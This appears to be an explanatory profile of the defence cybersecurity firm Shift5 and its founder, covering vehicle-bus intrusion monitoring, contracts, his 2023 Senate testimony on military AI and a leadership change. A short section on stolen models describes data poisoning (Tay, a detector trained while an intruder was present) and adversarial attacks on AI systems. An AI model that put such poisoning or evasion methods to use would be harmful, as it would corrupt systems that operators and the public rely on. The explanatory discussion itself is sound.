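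Telling an attack from a fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong. An impossible temperature reading that arrives on schedule may come from a failing sensor, while an extra command at the wrong moment looks more like the work of an intruder. But a careful attacker could imitate the failing sensor. Stan and colleagues describe an earlier satellite simulation in which researchers distinguished malicious software from the effects of radiation, but only by examining the results by hand.

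False alarms are another difficulty because there are so many messages. If a bus carried 1,000 messages a second, or 3.6 million an hour, and the detector wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, the crew would get 36 false alarms an hour. The crew would soon ignore the alarms, as the operators in GAO's report ignored the warning that was always red.

The software could wait for two suspicious messages in a row before raising an alarm. If its mistakes were independent, false alarms would then fall to about one every 2,800 hours. In practice the mistakes cluster, because a sharp turn or a worn part can make many consecutive messages look strange. Waiting for a second message would also let a single forged command pass without an alarm.

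### The same data for mechanics

A recording that can reveal an intruder also contains pressures, temperatures and fault codes. If a pump takes slightly longer each week to reach full pressure, a mechanic can replace it before it fails. Shift5's products included fault reports for crews and maintenance staff from the start.

This was important commercially because breakdowns are much more common than cyberattacks, so an operator could expect some return from the equipment even if no hacker ever attacked the fleet. It also helps with security. The operators who mistook a test attack for an ordinary crash might have noticed the difference if they had kept a record of what their ordinary crashes looked like.

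### Monitoring or redesign

An alternative to monitoring is to build computers that check who sent a message before acting on it. This addresses the cause and is the better choice for new vehicles. GAO found that adding security late is harder and more expensive than designing it in. For vehicles already in service, Stan and colleagues judged changes to the components of the 1553 bus to be "cost prohibitive" because so many aircraft and vehicles use it. New designs will also be slow to replace these vehicles. GAO reported in 2026 that major weapon programmes were taking an average of more than 12 years to deliver a capability.

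Even small repairs are slow. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Monitoring is a way to manage the risk in the meantime.

Monitoring that only listens to the bus leaves a good deal unprotected. It can warn the crew about a forged command but cannot stop it, because the command reaches the monitor and the target computer at the same moment. If an attacker takes over a sensor and makes it report false but believable values on schedule, the traffic may look normal. The monitor also misses anything that never crosses the bus, such as data stolen from a computer through its own radio link. And if an intruder is already present when the software learns what normal traffic looks like, it may treat the intruder's traffic as normal too.

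Shift5 has advertised stopping attacks as well as monitoring for them. Its 2019 products included intrusion prevention, and its October 2021 announcement, reprinted in CIO Influence as *Shift5 Raises $20 Million to Defend Planes, Trains, and Tanks from Cyberattacks*, mentions neutralising malicious data. But equipment that can block or alter messages can block a legitimate one by mistake, which is much more dangerous in flight than a false alarm.

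### Customers, investors and the $950 million ceiling

After its seed round, Shift5 grew through contracts first with several large US passenger rail systems and later with the Army and Air Force, according to ARLnow's *How a company that secures planes and trains nabbed $20M* (2021). Lospinoso told ARLnow that the best problems for a start-up are those people don't know they have. GAO had met weapon programme officials with this kind of problem, who were confident in the security of systems that nobody had tested.

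Airlines were slower to buy. In October 2021 Shift5 had rail and military customers but described only conversations with airline security officers. GovConWire reported a 2020 contract with the Air Force office responsible for making weapon systems resilient to cyberattack. The Air Force had set up that office in 2017, during the same push that produced the section 1647 assessments. US Special Operations Command signed a contract with Shift5 in October 2021.

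The sums in the company's announcements were of very different kinds:

| Date | Source of money | Amount | What Shift5 got |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Seed investors | $2.5 million | Investment |
| November 2020 | Army | $2.6 million | An agreement to supply prototype security kits for the Stryker combat vehicle |
| October 2021 | Series A investors | $20 million | Investment |
| February 2022 | Series B investors | $50 million | Investment |
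| 2022 | Air Force | Up to $950 million | The right to compete for orders |

The last amount is larger than all the others combined, but Shift5 was not guaranteed any of it. Potomac Officers Club's *Shift5 Secures $950M Air Force ABMS Support Contract* explains, although its headline suggests otherwise, that $950 million was the maximum value of an agreement open to multiple companies. The Air Force wanted suppliers for a project to connect its sensors and command systems, and the agreement allowed Shift5 to bid for each piece of work. Shift5's year-end announcement, *OT data and cybersecurity company plants roots in DC* (2022), listed the full $950 million among the "significant contracts" the company had secured and mentioned competing for orders only in the next item.

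The three investments total $72.5 million, the same amount that SiliconANGLE's *Operational technology cybersecurity startup Shift5 raises $50M for product development* (2022) says the company had raised by February 2022. Insight Partners led the Series B, and the venture group AEI HorizonX, which has ties to Boeing, joined later. Investors added another $33 million in the first half of 2023.

Sales are harder to judge because Shift5 is a private company. It told SiliconANGLE that it had reached annual recurring revenue of at least $10 million in its first year of product sales. It had announced contracts well before then, so much of its earlier income presumably came from prototypes and services, such as searching customers' equipment for vulnerabilities. The company had about 50 staff in November 2021 and reported that its headcount grew by 54% in 2022.

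## Senate testimony on AI and the move from chief executive to the board, 2023 to 2026

On 19 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's public release, Lospinoso made the case for Shift5's kind of technology in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity. The subcommittee wanted to know how AI could help the Pentagon and what limits the government should set on it. The other witnesses were Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works largely for the military, and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir.

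In his written statement, *Outside perspectives to inform understanding of the state of Artificial Intelligence*, Lospinoso claimed that most major weapon systems were not ready for AI and that the Pentagon could not protect them from hackers without it.

### Weapons that lose their data

An AI system learns from examples, so the military needs records of how its weapons behave before it can train a useful one. The computers in an aircraft or a tank produce this data constantly, but Lospinoso told the senators that most of it was lost before anyone collected it. He said that no weapon system in 2018 captured close to all of its data. While he was in the Army, it had driven him "absolutely crazy" that the military could take a submarine or an aircraft into combat without being able to collect or own the data its computers produced.

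He gave two reasons for this at the hearing, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). For some weapons, nobody had paid for the equipment to collect the data. For others, the main contractor restricted access to the data so that it could sell the government more products and services later. In his written statement, he added that some contracts prevented the Pentagon from extracting the data at all.

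Besides collecting the data, the services would need computers on vehicles to process it and a way to move terabytes of it from the field to data centres. Someone would also have to translate and label it. Lospinoso wrote that data scientists say such preparation takes up 90% of their time.

Matheny supported him with the example of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI. He said the hard part had been cleaning the data and getting networks to exchange data. Sankar, also citing Maven, argued instead that the Pentagon should not wait for perfect data before using AI, because it had found out that its data was bad by trying algorithms on it.

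Lospinoso said he completely agreed with everything he had heard, but he wrote in his statement that the algorithms become usable only once the data foundation exists. Sankar's advice works where some data already exists, as it did with drone video. It helps less with vehicles that record almost nothing, which were the ones Lospinoso was talking about.

### Whether security depends on AI

His second claim began with the weakness that Shift5 was founded to address. The computers inside a weapon accept every message they receive as genuine. The designers of some older weapons had assumed that nothing would connect to these systems after they left the factory. By 2023 many had radio links to satellites and other weapons, and mechanics routinely plugged laptops into them. An attacker could do enough damage just by keeping a squadron of fighters on the ground at the start of a war.

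Lospinoso thought that replacing the electronics would take too long and cost too much, so the military would have to monitor the messages instead. Because there would never be enough people to read them all, software would have to distinguish malicious messages from normal ones and attacks from failing parts. He called this a classification problem, the standard AI task of sorting items into categories, and said several algorithms were already very good at it.

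This is a good argument for automation, but it doesn't show that the automation has to be AI. Fixed rules can catch many forged commands, and Shift5's early products used them alongside machine learning. Lospinoso also recommended older remedies in the same statement, including patches, access controls and several layers of defence. Machine learning is most useful against attacks that nobody has thought to write a rule for, but Lospinoso didn't name an algorithm or give a false alarm rate.

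### What he asked Congress to buy

Lospinoso asked Congress to require that every major weapon system, old or new, collect, translate and share its data, and to provide the money. He wanted the money to go to products already on the market rather than more studies, and he wanted the Pentagon to own the data. When Senator Gary Peters asked about investment priorities, Lospinoso said the managers of older weapons had told him they lacked both funding and a formal requirement to improve security.

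Lospinoso's company, Shift5, sold the kind of product he was asking Congress to buy. In his statement, he credited "industry" with building certified hardware for use on board, software that records everything on every data bus, and tools that translate the results into a common format. This closely matches Shift5's own product line. He also wrote that the military had completed its first deployment across a whole fleet in 2022, but he did not name the fleet or the supplier. He testified as Shift5's chief executive, and the company's name was on every page of the statement, but no senator raised his commercial interest.

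The Government Accountability Office, which had nothing to sell, had independently reached a similar view of the weapons' vulnerability in a 2018 report. The report lends less support to the remedy, as Lospinoso told the Associated Press that it "didn't really talk about AI".

He had also seen the problem himself. In his statement, he mentions the vulnerability assessments that Congress ordered in the defence act for fiscal 2016, and immediately afterwards says that he and his colleagues had spent considerable time studying these systems. This implies that his tests for the Army were part of that programme.

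### The proposed pause

Four weeks before the hearing, a group of AI researchers and business leaders published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Senator Mike Rounds, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said he thought a pause was the greater risk because rivals would use it to get ahead, then asked the witnesses about the letter.

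All three opposed the pause. Matheny thought a verifiable international agreement would be close to impossible to negotiate, and he was not sure democracies would use the time well. Sankar asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days". He also worried that Chinese models, which had to reflect the state's ideology, might become the world's standard. Lospinoso called a pause impracticable. He said adversaries would carry on, and the United States would give up its leadership on ethics and norms while falling behind in cybersecurity and military uses.

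Lospinoso's objection is strong against a pause by American companies alone, but weaker against the pause the letter asked for, which would include all the main developers and let outsiders check compliance. The dispute then depends on whether such checks are possible, which only Matheny addressed. He also made the best argument for a pause that morning, that American laboratories needed to improve their security before a rival stole their models. OpenAI and Anthropic each made or announced a short pause in 2026, but these were voluntary and narrower than the one the letter proposed.

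Lospinoso opposed a pause but not regulation. He agreed with Matheny, who wanted the government to license the most capable models, and said that rules were unfortunately necessary because technical controls could not reliably prevent misuse. He also saw the internet as a warning, because its builders had focused on making it work and left security for later, and companies were now spending hundreds of billions of dollars to make up for it.

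Lospinoso told Bajak of the Associated Press after the hearing that he expected much the same to happen with AI. He predicted development would speed up and said "we might not pause enough" to do it securely and responsibly. He had no proposal for making companies slow down, apart from his general support for rules.

### Stolen models and poisoned data

Bajak began the interview by saying that Lospinoso had described two main threats to AI in his testimony, theft and data poisoning. According to the hearing transcript, Lospinoso told the senators about data poisoning and adversarial attacks, while Matheny repeatedly raised theft. Lospinoso did not dispute Bajak's summary in the published interview, which the Associated Press had edited for length.

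A thief who copies a trained model gets its abilities without the cost of developing it. Lospinoso told the senators that guarding models was worthwhile but would help only temporarily, because the methods behind them eventually appear in academic papers and doctoral theses. He thought data was the lasting advantage, since the United States could keep it to itself. Data was also the part of the problem his company worked on.

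Data poisoning corrupts the examples a system learns from. Lospinoso compared it to disinformation and gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, so a group of users fed it abuse until it began to produce inflammatory messages. Microsoft then took it offline. Lospinoso said that poisoning had happened but was not yet widespread.

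The same thing could happen to software that guards a vehicle. Suppose a detector learns from a month of recordings that one computer never sends more than 10 commands a second, and raises an alarm when that computer exceeds this rate. If an intruder were already present during that month and occasionally sent 40 commands a second, the detector would learn that 40 is normal, and a later attack at that rate would set off no alarm. The detector's code would be correct, so an engineer who checked only the code would not find the problem.

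An adversarial attack alters the input to an AI system that has already been trained. Lospinoso's example was a stop sign with a few dots stuck on it, which a self-driving car might mistake for a green light. He also wanted the United States to investigate using such methods itself. He suggested that data poisoning and adversarial attacks might weaken the Chinese government's surveillance and social scoring. Matheny also recommended research into breaking other countries' models.

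### How ready he thought the weapons were

Lospinoso told Bajak that the Pentagon was planning to add AI to "a house of cards". Many weapons were decades old, with digital parts fitted later, and an attacker who got into one would face little further resistance. He treated this as separate from the security of the AI itself, saying the weapons would be profoundly vulnerable even without AI. He said it was sometimes easier to build a new weapon than to redesign the electronics of an old one.

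He was firmest about lethal force, saying that neither the algorithms nor the data were ready for a weapon system to make lethal decisions and that "we are just so far from that". At the hearing he had expected other countries to develop autonomous weapons anyway, and he wanted the United States to keep investing in research on them while it worked out rules for their use. He did not say how reliable a weapon would have to be to change his mind, or who should decide that it was reliable enough.

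He also told the senators that he hoped pilots would stay in aircraft for a long time, because AI models were brittle, meaning they could fail badly in unfamiliar situations. He was talking about the models of early 2023, which were far less capable than the systems of 2026.

### Contracts and their ceilings

Shift5 continued to win military work after the hearing. By April 2024 the Army had hired it to add anomaly detection to HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Shift5 Books Army Contract for HIMARS Security & Maintenance*. The largest figures in its later announcements were $975 million for an Air Force agreement (Shift5, 2024) and $5 billion for a Navy one (Shift5, 2025), but both were again limits on what the government might spend with many suppliers.

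| Announced | Customer | Stated sum | What Shift5 got |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Air Force | $975 million ceiling | The right to compete for orders |
| January 2025 | Navy | $5 billion ceiling | The right to compete for orders, alongside more than 1,000 small businesses |
| December 2025 | Air Force | Up to $9.9 million | Work on the F-16's data bus |
| Mid-2026 | Army | $99 million | A five-year contract, probably paid order by order |

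The F-16 contract has by far the smallest figure of the four, but it covers specific work. Shift5 (2025) said it would develop upgrades to the fighter's MIL-STD-1553 data bus, install prototypes and get them accredited, with completion expected in 2027. The bus is the 1970s design that gives a computer no way to check who sent a message. Lospinoso had told the senators that the military could not redesign its weapons with secure electronics because of the time and expense, but the Air Force was now paying his company to improve the bus itself. Shift5 did not say whether the upgrades would let the F-16's computers verify a sender.

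Another project came close to what he had asked for in 2023. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme is replacing the systems that commanders use to receive information and give orders. Anduril, a defence technology company, leads one of the prototype efforts. Shift5 (2026) said that its software collects and translates data on the condition of vehicles, and that Anduril's network then carries the data to commanders and supply staff. Shift5 connected its software to the network in two months, and the 4th Infantry Division tried out the combined system in an exercise in February 2026. The $99.6 million agreement mentioned in Shift5's announcement is Anduril's, and Shift5 did not give its own share.

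The Army later gave Shift5 its own five-year, $99 million contract for the programme. The company's website lists the news above an announcement of 23 June 2026 and had it by 3 August, so it probably dates from the weeks between. The $99 million is more likely a ceiling, though the headline presents it as money secured. Rune Technologies, another supplier to the programme, won a $99 million Army contract in June, and the Department of War (the Pentagon's name since 2025) said it would set the funding with each order. FedOps describes that sum as a maximum over five years. Intelligence Community News' *Raft secures US Army data, AI contract* reported that the software company Raft announced in August a five-year Army contract for the same amount, also funded order by order. The Army seems to be using a standard form of agreement, though Shift5's may have different terms.

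### Investment and revenue

In September 2025 Shift5 closed a $75 million Series C round led by the investment firm Hedosophia. The other investors included Insight Partners, AE Industrial Partners and the venture arm of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor. The round brought the total announced investment in the company to about $180 million.

Washington Technology found that Shift5 had about $11.3 million in unclassified revenue from prime contracts, those held directly with the government, in the year to January 2026. About $10.3 million (91%) came from the Air Force and the other $1 million from Special Operations Command. Almost none came from the Army or Navy, despite the HIMARS work and the Navy's $5 billion ceiling.

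The figure understates Shift5's total sales, perhaps by a lot, because it leaves out classified work, subcontracts and private customers such as railways and the airline JetBlue. But it is the only sales figure for the period that does not come from the company. Shift5 spoke of "significant momentum" in January 2026, and in June it reported the best first quarter in its history. It gave no revenue figures either time, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was, or whether it came from new customers or larger orders from existing ones.

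### A new chief executive

On 26 January 2026, less than eight weeks after the F-16 announcement, Shift5 named Toby Magsig as president and interim chief executive. Magsig had spent 26 years in the Army, where he commanded an airborne infantry brigade and later the organisation that runs the Army's largest annual experiments with new technology. He came from the defence contractor L3Harris, where he ran an autonomous systems business.

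Shift5 (2026) said Lospinoso would leave daily management but remain as founder and board member, concentrating on long-term vision, major product initiatives and important outside relationships. Lospinoso said the arrangement let him stay focused on the hardest product problems and that Magsig was the right person to lead the company. The chairman, Rich Clarke, a retired general and former head of Special Operations Command, said the company was moving to mass deployment and needed Magsig's operational discipline.

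Washington Technology's report closely followed this account. Bruno was blunter in Aviation Week, writing in *Shift5 Founding CEO Steps Aside* that the company "has replaced its co-founding CEO immediately". The reports agree on the facts, but Bruno's wording presents the change as the company's decision, while the announcement focuses on what Lospinoso would do next. Neither establishes who proposed it. The word "interim" shows that the board had not yet chosen a permanent successor when Lospinoso gave up the job.

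The board made Magsig's appointment permanent on 23 June 2026, as Washington Technology's *Shift5's board stays with Magsig, names him full-time CEO* reported. It also promoted three executives and hired a chief legal officer. Shift5 (2026) announced that Ronak Shah, the chief technology officer, would continue to lead the engineering and product teams. That announcement does not mention Lospinoso, so the source for describing him as a board member is still the January announcement. It did not say how much time he would give to the company or whether he would have his own staff.
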